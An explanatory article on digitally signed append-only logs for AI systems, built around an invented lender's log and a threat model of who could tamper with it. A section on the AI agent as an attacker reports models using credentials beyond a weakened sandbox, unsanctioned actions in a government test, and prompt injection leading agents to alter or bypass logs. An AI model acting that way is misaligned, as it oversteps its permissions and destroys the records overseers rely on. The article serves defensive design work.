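# Publicly readable, digitally signed append-only logs for AI systems

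## What a signed append-only log is

A signed append-only log is a record that anyone can read and check. Only the holder of a private key can add valid entries. "Append-only" means new entries go at the end and old ones stay as they were. "Signed" means each entry carries a value, computed with the private key, that no longer matches if anyone changes the entry. A log for an AI system would record what the system did and how people changed it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for the log. The recorder is the software or device that writes and signs the entries. Readers might include a regulator, a court, a journalist or a customer who received a bad decision.

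*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which version of the model was answering customers that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many current deployments, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. An ordinary log would bring them together in one place, but the problem would remain that the bank under investigation holds the log.

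### What an AI system's log could hold

An entry is one record in the log, with its position, time, content (or a short fingerprint of the content) and signature. Almost any event in an AI system's development or deployment can be logged. For development, Ojewale and colleagues list the versions of the training data and code, training settings, test results and a checksum of the finished model. For deployment, they list prompt templates, the settings that shape the model's answers, the tools it may call, and any return to an earlier version. A numerical cut-off, such as the score above which a lender approves a loan, belongs with these because changing it changes outcomes even though the model stays the same.

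Once the system is in use, the log can record individual requests and responses, triggered safety filters and incidents. To limit volume and protect privacy, these entries can contain fingerprints and redacted summaries that point to fuller internal records. Each human approval, or waiver of a standard control, gets its own entry with the name of the person responsible, the reason and the scope.

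A log can also record the tool calls of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through software tools. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a recorder for agents on personal computers. Each entry holds the actor and the action's type (observe, create, mutate or execute), target, content and time. Some actions require a human's approval. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that moves permission checks off the machine where the agent runs and logs every decision on a tool call.

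Who was at fault can depend on the order of such events. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with a limit of $20,000. Partway through a negotiation of several days, the buyer cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. Log entries for the check, the cut and the purchase would show that sequence, but not why the agent's designers let it check only once. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail gives the sequence of events, and that working out causes and responsibility still takes human judgement.

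### A lender's log

This example uses an invented lender and invented figures. The lender scores loan applications with a model and approves those at or above a threshold. Its log has eight entries, numbered from zero.

| Entry | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| e0 | 1 September | Test results for version 4.1 of the scoring model |
| e1 | 2 September | Head of credit risk approves version 4.1, with a threshold of 640 |
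| e2 | 8 September | Application A: score 612, refused |
| e3 | 15 September | Approval threshold lowered from 640 to 600 |
| e4 | 17 September | Application B: score 615, approved |
| e5 | 30 September | Monthly test of approval rates by age group |
| e6 | 5 October | Correction to e2: the score was 621, not 612; the refusal stands |
| e7 | 12 October | Version 4.2 replaces version 4.1 |

On 30 September, after e5, the lender sent its regulator a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's size, here six entries, and a single value that depends on every entry.

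When the lender found the wrong score in e2, it left e2 unchanged and added e6, so a reader can see the mistake, the correction and the date of each. The position of e3 also matters, because refusing applicant A was right under a threshold of 640 but would have been wrong under 600. A lender that lowered its threshold on 1 September but kept refusing people like A by mistake would have a reason to give e3 a later date, which would make those refusals look correct.

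### Hash functions

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Its hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba; for "Hello", with a capital, it begins 185f8db3. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names two properties that an approved hash function should have:

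- **One-way:** given a hash chosen in advance, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- **Collision-resistant:** nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.

Pairs of inputs with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible inputs than the 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 hashes. The claim is that finding a pair would take an impossible amount of computing. A lender that could construct two versions of e3 with the same hash, one lowering the threshold to 600 and one leaving it at 640, could publish the hash today and decide next year which version to produce. Hash functions weaken with age. NIST has barred an older one, SHA-1, from use in making new signatures because attacks showed it was less secure than cryptographers had thought.

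A hash by itself can reveal accidental changes but gives little protection against deliberate ones. If e3 is stored in the same file as its hash, whoever edits e3 can also replace the hash with a new one that matches. NIST's *Special Publication 800-175B*, a guide to cryptography for US federal agencies, therefore advises against relying on a hash alone unless the risk of such a substitution is very low.

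### Key pairs and digital signatures

A digital signature closes that gap because making one requires a private key that the forger lacks. The signer holds two mathematically related keys, a private signing key that produces signatures and a public verification key that lets anyone check them. The verification key can't be used to make signatures, and nobody can efficiently work out the signing key from it.

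Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea in 1976. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, set out precisely what a signature scheme consists of. At its centre are three algorithms:

- **Generate keys:** G(k) → (vk, sk). From a security parameter k, which governs such things as the length of signatures, the algorithm produces a verification key vk and a signing key sk. It must use randomness, or an attacker could predict sk.
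- **Sign:** Sign(sk, m) → s. From the signing key and a message m, the algorithm produces a signature s.
- **Verify:** Verify(vk, m, s) → valid or invalid.

In the lender's log the message is an entry. To sign e3, the recorder computes the entry's hash, feeds the hash and the signing key into the signing algorithm, and stores the resulting signature with the entry. A reader who later receives e3 hashes the copy that arrived and feeds this hash, the signature and the verification key into the verification algorithm. If somebody has changed 600 to 620 in the meantime, the hash comes out different and verification fails. For the same reason nobody can cut the signature off e3 and attach it to e4, as a forger might with a scanned image of a handwritten signature. The 2023 standard from NIST approves three families of signature algorithm, RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA, which differ in their mathematics.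 It leaves algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers to separate NIST publications. (EdDSA takes the entry itself as input, and the hashing happens inside the algorithm.)

### What "unforgeable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues noticed that people were calling signature schemes "secure" without naming the attack they were secure against. They ranked the ways a scheme can break, from worst to mildest. In the worst case, an attacker recovers the signing key. In the next, the attacker can sign any message without the key. In the third, the attacker can sign one particular message chosen beforehand. In the mildest, the attacker can produce a valid signature on some new message, even a nonsensical one.

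The standard they proposed rules out even this mildest break by an attacker who knows the verification key and can ask the real signer to sign messages m₁, m₂, …, m_q, choosing each after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The attacker wins by producing a message m\* and a signature s\* such that Verify(vk, m\*, s\*) is valid and the signer never signed m\*. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing wins with more than negligible probability. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/p(k) for every polynomial p as the security parameter k grows.

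A signature scheme should be secure even if the attacker picks the messages to be signed, because some signers have little control over what they sign. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a notary public, who has to sign more or less whatever documents people bring in. An AI system's recorder is in much the same position, since loan applicants decide what to write in their applications and users of an agent decide what to ask of it. If the log is public, the attacker can also read the resulting signatures. The RSA scheme in its original form fails under these conditions, because the signature of a product equals the product of the signatures. An attacker who wants a signature on m₁ × m₂ can ask for signatures on m₁ and m₂ separately and multiply them. Current RSA standards have the signer sign a specially formatted hash of the message, so multiplying two signatures no longer produces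 a valid one.

A signature that can't be forged can still be copied, so each entry's signed content needs to include its position and time. Otherwise a real approval could appear twice. The protection against forgery also ends as soon as someone steals the signing key. It depends, too, on mathematical problems that people believe are hard, and that belief can turn out to be wrong. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

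A valid signature identifies the signer only if the reader already knows whose verification key it is. NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and attribute it to the President of the United States. A valid signature also doesn't show that the message is true. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between AI agents, a verifier checks "that the signer *signed*, not that the signer was *right*". For example, the original e2 had a valid signature even though its score of 612 was wrong.

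### Why a shared secret is not enough

The message authentication code (MAC) is an older and faster way to protect data. It uses a single secret key K. The writer computes a short tag from K and the message, and a reader who also has K recomputes the tag and compares the two. HMAC, the most common version, computes the tag with a hash function.

Designers of AI logs do use HMAC. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on safety controls for language-model agents that run in loops, gives each log entry eⱼ the tag hⱼ = HMAC_K(j ‖ eⱼ ‖ hⱼ₋₁), where ‖ means joining the pieces together. The tag covers the entry's position, its content and the previous tag. The paper proves that an attacker who does not have the key K cannot alter the authenticated entries without detection. This is a reasonable trade-off for a log that one organisation keeps and checks by itself.

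HMAC is unsuitable when outsiders need to check the log. Suppose the lender gave the regulator its HMAC key, K. The regulator could then verify every entry, but could also write a new e3 with a threshold of 500 and a valid tag. If the lender published K so that everybody could check the log, everybody could forge it. The lender could also disown an embarrassing entry by claiming that the regulator had made it up, and the tag would not show which of them wrote it. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), a draft NIST specification, states that the assurance a MAC provides is "not transferable to third parties", whereas a digital signature's is.

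The lender could give each reader a different key and attach a separate tag for each, which would be manageable with one regulator. But the regulator could not use its tags as proof in court, since it could have computed them itself, and a member of the public who had never contacted the lender would have no key at all. The number of keys also grows quickly when many organisations must check one another. For 1,000 parties, NIST counts 499,500 shared keys if every pair has its own, compared with 1,000 key pairs for signatures. Signatures need more computing per entry, but a log that the public can check has to use them.

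### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Cryptography can make a record tamper-evident, meaning that changes leave signs a reader can detect, but not tamper-proof, meaning that nobody can change it. A signature can't stop whoever controls the disk from overwriting e3 or wiping the whole file. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that aims to make it impossible for an attacker who captures a machine to "undetectably modify or destroy" entries written before the capture, but doesn't prevent changes that can be detected.

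Software vendors also use "append-only" for a database setting that makes the database refuse commands to edit or delete. The setting is useful against mistakes and ordinary users, but an administrator with enough rights can turn it off, change a row and turn it back on. Zhang concedes a similar weakness in a more elaborate design that protects the entries with a tree of hashes, since someone with full control of the computer can stop the recorder, alter the storage and rebuild the tree.

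Linking entries by hashes alone does not solve this. In *aiAuthZ*, each row of the log contains the hash of the previous row, so editing a single row breaks the links. But a privileged user who rewrites the entire table can recompute all the hashes, and the fraud can then be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere. The demonstration software that Ojewale and colleagues published has the same weakness because it links entries with plain SHA-256, which needs no key.

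Signatures prevent the administrator who lacks the signing key from changing an entry undetected. The lender, however, controls the recorder and can have it sign a second version of e3 that passes every signature check. The checkpoint of 30 September would expose this replacement, because the value the regulator holds for the first six entries would no longer match the log. The regulator holds no value covering e6 or e7, so the lender could still replace either without contradicting any statement it has made.

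## Who might tamper with the log and what each could do

The lender has good reasons to change its own log and holds the signing key, but other parties could also tamper with the log. A threat model lists who might attack a system, what each attacker can reach and what each wants. It must also list which useful properties of the log an attacker could break, because a log can lose one and keep others.

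### Eight properties

- **Authorship:** the entry came from the recorder whose key signed it.
- **Unchanged content:** the entry reads as it did when the recorder signed it.
- **Order:** the entries stand in the sequence in which the recorder wrote them, with no gap in the middle.
- **No truncation:** nobody has removed the newest entries.
- **No split view:** every reader gets the same log.
- **Completeness:** the recorder recorded every event that it should have.
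- **Truth of the content:** the entry matches what happened.
- **Availability:** readers can get the log, along with any files they need to make sense of it.

The signature on e1 shows that the lender's recorder wrote "head of credit risk approves version 4.1", but it doesn't show that the head of credit risk approved anything, because that person signed nothing. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a logging design for AI agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They recommend that an approval carry a signature or token tied to the person who gave it, since a typed name is weak evidence of approval.

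Truncation and incompleteness both leave entries missing from the log. If someone truncates the log, anyone who kept a copy that includes the removed entries can expose the cut. An event that never reached the recorder leaves no such evidence, because it has no entry number, creates no gap in the numbering and appears in no old copy. The threat model of Bindschaedler and colleagues covers four attacks: editing entries, deleting them, reordering them and showing different histories to different readers. Their design protects the events that reach the recorder, and they state that completeness is not a goal.

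They also treat availability separately. Suppose e2 held only a hash of applicant A's form, and the lender lost the form. The entry would still verify, but nobody could find out what A had written. Publishing the hash more widely would not help, because someone still has to keep the form and agree to hand it over.

### Outsiders, insiders and operators

An outsider who breaks into the lender's systems usually wants to hide the break-in, though a criminal might damage the log to extort money. With access only to the stored log, the intruder's best attack is to delete the newest entries, which would describe the intrusion. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, mention an early defense by Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an attacker could not erase the record remotely. An intruder who reaches the recorder can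 do much more, because the signing key is there.

In this threat model, the administrator works for the lender and can edit the database but has no signing key. Suppose the administrator set the threshold to 600 by mistake on 15 September and wants to remove e3. Editing the stored entry would invalidate its signature. Deleting it after the recorder has written e4 would leave a jump in the entry numbers from 2 to 4. The administrator's best chance is therefore to delete e3 before the recorder writes e4.

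Whether deleting the latest entry, e3, leaves a gap depends on how the recorder numbers its entries. If the recorder keeps its own count, the next entry gets number 4 and the gap exposes the deletion. If it adds one to the last number in the database, which is now 2, the next entry gets number 3 and there is no gap. An administrator who kept a copy of the old e3 would then have two validly signed entries for the same position and could show whichever was more convenient.

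The operator controls the signing key, the recorder's clock and the choice of which events to send to the recorder. It may face fines or lawsuits over what the log contains. It can sign a backdated replacement for any entry, or write a second log and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. The easiest attack is to leave an event out, which requires no forgery.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that current tools for monitoring agents are designed for one party to both produce and read the records. That works for debugging but works badly in disputes, which can involve more than one operator. In one of their scenarios, a company's agent hands a task to another company's agent, the result causes harm, and the companies disagree about whether anyone authorised it. Each company has its own log and a reason to alter it.

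A log-hosting service stores the signed entries and sends them to readers. It has no signing key, so it can't write entries, but it decides what each reader receives. It might want to hide that it lost data in an outage, or it might give in to pressure from an important customer. Its best attack is to send the regulator an old copy that ends at e5, while sending all eight entries to the lender when the lender checks its own log. The regulator would not see the corrected score in e6 or the new model version in e7.

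Checkpoints alone don't necessarily expose this. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft specification for logs about AI agents, requires anyone monitoring a log to treat two different checkpoints for the same log size as evidence of misbehaviour. An old checkpoint for six entries and a new one for eight have different sizes, so the rule doesn't apply to the stale copy.

Readers can also attack a log. A regulator might want to strengthen a weak case or hide that it ignored a warning, and a competitor might want to embarrass the lender. Schneier and Kelsey allowed for such readers by including a verifier who is trusted to read certain records but not to change them. A reader has only a copy of the log and the verification key, so it can't forge an entry. But it could give a court entries e0 to e5 and claim that the lender never corrected applicant A's score. If the lender produced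 e6 to show that it had, the reader could claim that the lender wrote e6 after the complaint and backdated it, and the signature on e6 would not prove when it was written.

A reader could also invent a log, sign it with a new key, and publish it as the lender's. This would fool only people who don't know the lender's real verification key.

### The AI agent as an attacker

The threat model should treat the AI agent separately, because the log describes the agent's actions and the agent may be able to change it. Many agents have tools for editing files, and the recorder may run on the same machine. An agent whose tools can modify the stored log can delete entries. If it can also use the signing key, it can sign its own entries, which readers can't distinguish from the recorder's.

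An agent with neither kind of access can still affect what the log contains. It may find a way to bypass the recorder, or the recorder may copy the agent's own description of what it did, which effectively lets the agent write its own log. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid some of this by having the recorder store the command that ran and its result, but not the agent's interpretation.

Anthropic tested how often its models go outside their allotted space, using a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of the computer). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

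A signing key is a credential, so the result is directly relevant to where one should be kept. Access to Mythos is restricted, but the result matters to more than a few specialist users because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the generally available Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. The test doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, which could be lower because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and the test was not about logs. The rate could also be higher, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

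Mythos 5 had also gone beyond its instructions in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests AI models. The institute asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations.

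An agent could do any of this without wanting to deceive anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 used workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own, and the monitoring found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. That is reassuring about motive, as far as the monitoring can be trusted, but an agent that treats a full disk or a failed write as an obstacle to its task could still damage the log.

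The agent might also tamper with the log because someone else wants it to. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. An outsider could use this method to control whatever the agent can reach, including the log, without breaking into the lender's systems.

In Hood's draft, the platform that governs the agents signs every log entry, so an agent that never holds the platform's signing key can't forge entries about itself. The draft also says that an agent can't omit its own records. That is true of this log only because its required entries cover the creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation of an agent's identity, all of which the platform carries out itself. In a log of tool calls, an agent might avoid being recorded by finding a route that the recorder doesn't monitor. The design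 also gives the platform both the log and the key, so it doesn't reduce the operator's opportunities to tamper.

### What a signature on each entry protects

The table assumes that the recorder signs each log entry separately, along with its position and time, and does nothing else. It also assumes that everyone except the reader has access to the stored log. "Protected" means that a reader who checks the signatures and positions would notice the attack. "Open" means that the signature gives no protection. "Key" means that the property is protected only as long as the attacker cannot access the signing key. A dash means that the attacker cannot attempt the attack.

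| Property | Outsider | Administrator | Operator | Hosting service | AI agent | Regulator or reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Key | Protected | Protected | Protected | Key | Protected |
| Unchanged content | Key | Protected | Open | Protected | Key | Protected |
| Order | Key | Protected | Open | Protected | Key | Protected |
| No truncation | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
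| No split view | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | – |
| Completeness | Open | Open | Open | – | Open | – |
| Truth of the content | Open | Open | Open | – | Open | – |
| Availability | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | – |

Signatures protect most against the administrator and the hosting service, because neither can write or alter an entry. They can only tamper by withholding entries. For the administrator, this assumes that the recorder never uses a position twice. The descriptions of what a regulator or reader could do assume that other people know the lender's real verification key.

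For the outsider and the agent, the top three rows depend on where the operator keeps the signing key. An operator that, for convenience, stores the key in a file the agent can read loses protection in all three rows.

The operator's single "Protected" needs a qualification. A valid signature ties the lender to an entry, but the lender can claim that someone stole its key and signed the entry. It could even leak its own key to make that claim believable.

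### Entries written after a takeover

Some of these gaps can be narrowed, but a limit that Schneier and Kelsey identified in the 1990s still applies. Once an attacker controls the recording machine, that machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write", and no security measure can make those entries trustworthy. A design can still expose tampering with entries written before the takeover, but preventing their deletion takes something physical, such as a write-once disk or Stoll's printer.

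Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt the same boundary for AI agents. They call the moment of takeover t_c and claim nothing about the truth of what the machine writes after it. Suppose an intruder takes over the lender's recorder on 20 September. A good design could still protect e0 to e4, but e5, e6 and e7 would be only as reliable as the intruder. Signatures alone wouldn't protect even the earlier entries if one key signed them all, because the intruder could use that key to replace e0 to e4. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme to solve this problem.

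The lender may not know the date of the takeover. If it discovers the intruder on 10 October and can establish only that the break-in happened after 5 September, a careful reader has to doubt every entry from e2 onwards. The log can't supply the date, because an intruder who controls the recorder can keep writing entries that look normal.

If a machine sends its log entries to a trusted computer elsewhere, a takeover endangers only the entries it has not yet sent. Schneier and Kelsey suggested basing the interval between transfers on how often the machine's owner expects a takeover. If the owner expected one every minute, the machine should send its entries at least once or twice a minute. Schneier and Kelsey assumed that takeovers would be unusual and that the machine would normally be controlled by honest people.

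That assumption is weaker for AI systems. An agent that shares a machine with its recorder is present from the first entry, so if it has enough access to control the recorder, no earlier period is clearly safe. The same is true of a dishonest operator, who controls the recorder from the start. In the lender's log, t_c would then come before e0, so every entry would fall after the boundary and the log could not be used to establish that any of them was true.

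## Signing an entry and recording a modification

A signature protects only the bytes that the recorder signed, so its value depends on what the recorder puts into them and how. For e2, the refusal of applicant A, the recorder takes five steps:

1. **Collect the fields.** The scoring system sends the application, score and decision. The recorder adds the log's name, the position (2) and the time.
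2. **Write the content in a fixed byte form.** The same facts must always produce the same bytes.
3. **Hash the content.**
4. **Sign.** The recorder joins the content's hash to the log's name, the position, the time and the hash of e1, and signs the result.
5. **Store.** The recorder saves these fields, the signature and the content.

### One record, two byte forms

JSON, a text format that most software can read, allows many ways of writing the same record. These two lines contain the same facts about applicant A:

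```
{"application":"A","decision":"refused","score":612}
{"score": 612, "application": "A", "decision": "refused"}
```

A program that reads either line gets the same data, but the first line is 52 bytes long and the second is 57, so their hashes differ. Suppose the recorder signs the first line and stores the record in a database that splits it into columns. When the regulator asks for e2, the database reassembles the record as the second line. The regulator hashes that line and verification fails, even though the data hasn't changed.

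The regulator can't tell from the failed check alone whether the cause was an encoding bug or tampering. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format for AI agents in which a verifier must flag the log as tampered with if a recomputed hash doesn't match the stored one. A bug could therefore put an honest lender under suspicion. If such bugs were common, readers might start ignoring failed checks, which would help anyone who had altered an entry.

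Sharif's format avoids the problem by using a canonical form, which allows only one way to write each record. The rules come from RFC 8785, a specification for canonical JSON by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020). They sort the field names, remove the spaces between items, fix the format of numbers (612, never 612.0) and encode text as UTF-8. Applying them to either line above produces the first line.

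The rules leave text values alone, so "10:00Z" and "10:00+00:00" mean the same time but give different bytes. They also treat numbers as ordinary JavaScript numbers, which can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³. Application numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 could therefore produce the same bytes, and a signature on one would be valid for the other. Writing long identifiers as text avoids this.

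CBOR, a binary alternative to JSON, needs similar rules. It can represent the score 612 in three bytes (19 02 64) or five (1a 00 00 02 64). Deterministic CBOR allows only the shortest form and fixes the order of the fields.

Another option, described in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), is to sign the record's bytes as they stand. The reader must receive exactly those bytes. This is simpler, but if any program along the way parses the record and writes it out differently, the copy no longer verifies.

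*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) combines the two methods. The recorder writes canonical JSON and packs those bytes together with the signature, so the reader can hash them directly. However, the definition of the content hash doesn't make clear whether to include the short header that CBOR puts in front of a block of bytes to give its length. For the record above, one programmer might hash 52 bytes and another 54, and their programs would then reject each other's entries.

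### What each signed field blocks

The signature on entry i is:

sᵢ = Sign(sk, L ‖ i ‖ tᵢ ‖ pᵢ ‖ cᵢ)

Here sk is the signing key, L the log's identity, i the position, tᵢ the time, pᵢ the hash of the previous entry and cᵢ the hash of the content. Each field blocks a different attack by someone without the signing key.

| Signed field | Attack it blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log identity, L | Copying an entry into another log | An approval from the lender's test log appears in the live log |
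| Position, i | Reusing an entry elsewhere in the same log | A copy of e3 at position 8 appears to lower the threshold again |
| Time, tᵢ | Changing the date after signing | The administrator moves e3 to 1 September |
| Previous entry's hash, pᵢ | Attaching an entry to a different history | e4 follows an altered e3 |
| Content hash, cᵢ | Changing the content | A's score becomes 645 |

The recorder must also join the fields unambiguously. If it runs the text together, the entries for position 12 in a log called "loans" and position 2 in a log called "loans1" both begin "loans12". A signature made for one log could then be valid in the other. Emirdag prevents this ambiguity in the hash that links records by giving most fields a fixed length, with 32 bytes for each of two hashes and 8 for the time. The agent's identifier can vary in length, so four bytes before it record its size.

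The time field is only as reliable as the recorder that sets it. Emirdag has the recorder sign both the time when the action finished and the time when the recorder captured it. The records go to a log service independent of the operator, which must reject any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its capture time. If the lender submitted e3 on 15 September but dated the threshold change 1 September, a reader would see a two-week gap between the two times. The gap might have an innocent reason, but the lender would have to explain it.

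Information that arrives after signing has to stay outside the signed bytes. Emirdag's signed record includes an optional field for the time the log service accepted the record, which the recorder can't know when it signs. Filling in the field afterwards would change the content hash and invalidate the signature. Readers can instead use the acceptance time in the separate receipt that the log service signs.

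### Corrections, withdrawals and deletions

To correct e2, the lender adds e6, which could contain:

- **Type:** correction
- **Entry replaced:** e2, by position and hash
- **Change:** score 612 becomes 621; the refusal stands
- **Author:** data-quality officer
- **Reason:** staff re-entered the score by hand after an outage and swapped two digits

The hash of e2 identifies which version e6 corrects, since the lender could sign two. The reader can tell from the reason what the lender based its decision on. Here the model produced 621 and only the record was wrong. If the model had produced 612 because someone mistyped the applicant's income, the lender would have based its decision on a wrong score.

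A correction means the old entry was wrong from the start, while a change such as e3 means the old value was right until a certain date. Withdrawals are usually changes. If the head of credit risk withdrew approval of version 4.1 on 3 October, the model would count as approved before that date and unapproved after it. The withdrawal should include the date it takes effect, or readers may disagree about whether the model was approved when a particular decision was made.

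The lender can also record a deletion in a new entry that names the entry affected, the person who removed its content and the reason. The signature on e2 covers the content's hash, so it still verifies if the lender deletes only the stored content. Erasing personal data completely can take more than this.

Sharif proposes overwriting the old record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, time and signature, and adds the date and reason for the deletion. But the signature covered the old content, so it no longer verifies. The next record contains the original record's hash, which doesn't match the tombstone's. Sharif therefore also stores the original hash in the tombstone, so that verifiers can accept the mismatch.

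Sharif's deletion rule doesn't require a new signature on the tombstone, so the administrator could overwrite e3, claim that a customer had asked for the deletion, and copy the original hash from e4. A verifier that requires valid signatures would reject lawful deletions, and exempting tombstones from that requirement would let this fraud through. The tombstone also has no standard field identifying who deleted the record. A separate signed deletion entry solves both problems.

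### Working out the current state

A reader finds the current state by starting from an empty state and applying the entries in order: Sᵢ = apply(Sᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), where eᵢ is entry i and Sᵢ is the state after it. The table shows the entries that change the model, the threshold or applicant A's record.

| After entry | Model version | Threshold | A's score | A's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 4.1 | 640 | – | – |
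| e2 | 4.1 | 640 | 612 | Refused |
| e3 | 4.1 | 600 | 612 | Refused |
| e6 | 4.1 | 600 | 621 | Refused |
| e7 | 4.2 | 600 | 621 | Refused |

The last row could mislead a reader, because it shows a refusal with a score of 621 and a threshold of 600. To judge the refusal, the reader must compare the corrected score with the threshold that applied on 8 September.

The reader can also reconstruct what the log showed on a particular day. Applying only e0 to e4 gives the log as it stood on 20 September, which shows A's score as 612. If the lender told A that day that the score was 612, a regulator could use this version to check whether the lender was being honest.

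The log needs a rule for repeated corrections. If two entries both correct e2, the reader can't tell whether whoever wrote the second knew about the first. The lender could require each correction to name the latest version, so anyone correcting A's score again would have to name e6.

An entry's signature can't show whether the entry was later corrected. The recorder signed e2 before its correction, e6, existed, so e2 can't point to e6. Someone who receives only e2 gets a valid signature and the wrong score. To find e6, a reader must search all the later entries or rely on an index, and an operator that maintains the index could leave corrections out.

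### Separate keys for approval and recording

Tying an approval to a person, as Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend, takes a second key. The head of credit risk signs the proposed change with a personal key, and the recorder includes that signature in the entry before signing the entry with its own key. The approval could have this form:

a = Sign(sk_A, L ‖ Hash(change) ‖ n ‖ expiry)

Here sk_A is the approver's private key, and n is a random number that identifies this approval. The approver can't sign the position because the recorder hasn't assigned it yet. Without n or an expiry date, anyone who controls the recorder could reuse an old approval. For example, if the lender raised the threshold back to 640 in November, that person could reuse the September approval to lower it again without the head's knowledge. A reader can prevent this by rejecting any approval whose n has already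 appeared in the log.

Sharif's format has optional random numbers to detect copied records, but its verification steps check for repeats only within a session (a single run of the agent). An approval number must be unique across the whole log.

The approval must also cover the exact change. *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (Munoz, 2026) describes a permit for AI agents that commits to the canonical bytes of the request the agent will send, so a third party can detect whether anyone altered the request after approval. Without such a commitment, the head of credit risk might approve "a lower threshold" and the recorder could fill in any number.

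If the recorder and the head have separate keys, someone who takes over the recorder can't forge the head's approval, and the head can't add an entry alone. This protection disappears if the lender keeps both keys on the same server. The recorder can also still fail to log an approval, so the head should keep a copy of anything they sign.

For similar reasons, an agent shouldn't hold the recorder's key. In the March 2026 version of Sharif's format, the agent signed its own records. For agents above the two lowest trust levels, the August version recommends that a separate component write and sign the records, such as a gateway that the agent's requests pass through. But the verification steps still use the agent's public key, so a reader who followed them literally would reject a gateway's valid signatures.

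### What non-repudiation shows about a person

Non-repudiation means that a signer can't credibly deny having signed something. A valid signature on e3's approval shows that whoever signed it had access to the key belonging to the head of credit risk. It doesn't show that the head was at the computer, or that the screen displayed a threshold of 600 when the software signed that value. Keeping the key on a physical token with a PIN makes misuse harder, but an assistant who borrows the token and knows the PIN can produce an equally valid signature.

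Sharif presents signatures as providing non-repudiation. Birkholz and colleagues argue that a signature isn't enough, because the signer can claim that someone stole the key or dispute when the signing happened. They recommend independent evidence, such as a receipt from an outside log service. Their position is more convincing. If the head claimed in October that someone had stolen the key before 15 September, the signature would contain no evidence against this. A receipt dated 15 September would show that the signature existed before the head reported any theft, but it wouldn't show who made the signature.

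Many entries record decisions that no person made. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, points out that when the actor is an algorithm, the record must identify the system version, configuration and operating parameters behind the decision. For e4, the signed content would include model version 4.1 and the threshold of 600. The recorder's signature would then commit the lender to a specific account of how it approved applicant B.

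According to IETF's *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a valid signed receipt for an agent's action doesn't show that the agent acted correctly or safely, or that the action had any effect in the world.

### What three proposed formats sign

Birkholz et al., Sharif, and Emirdag have published their formats as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents and not yet standards. Birkholz et al. and Emirdag use COSE_Sign1, a standard envelope for data with one signature. The envelope contains the data, a protected header, an unprotected header, and a signature that covers only the data and the protected header. Emirdag's format is designed for SCITT, an architecture in which operators submit signed statements to a log service and get receipts back.

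| | Birkholz and colleagues | Sharif | Emirdag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 31 August 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 13 April 2026; expired 15 October |
| What one signature covers | A conversation record | One event | One significant action |
| Signature required | No | No | Yes |
| Byte form | Bytes as written | Canonical JSON | Canonical JSON |
| Signed position number | No | No | Yes |
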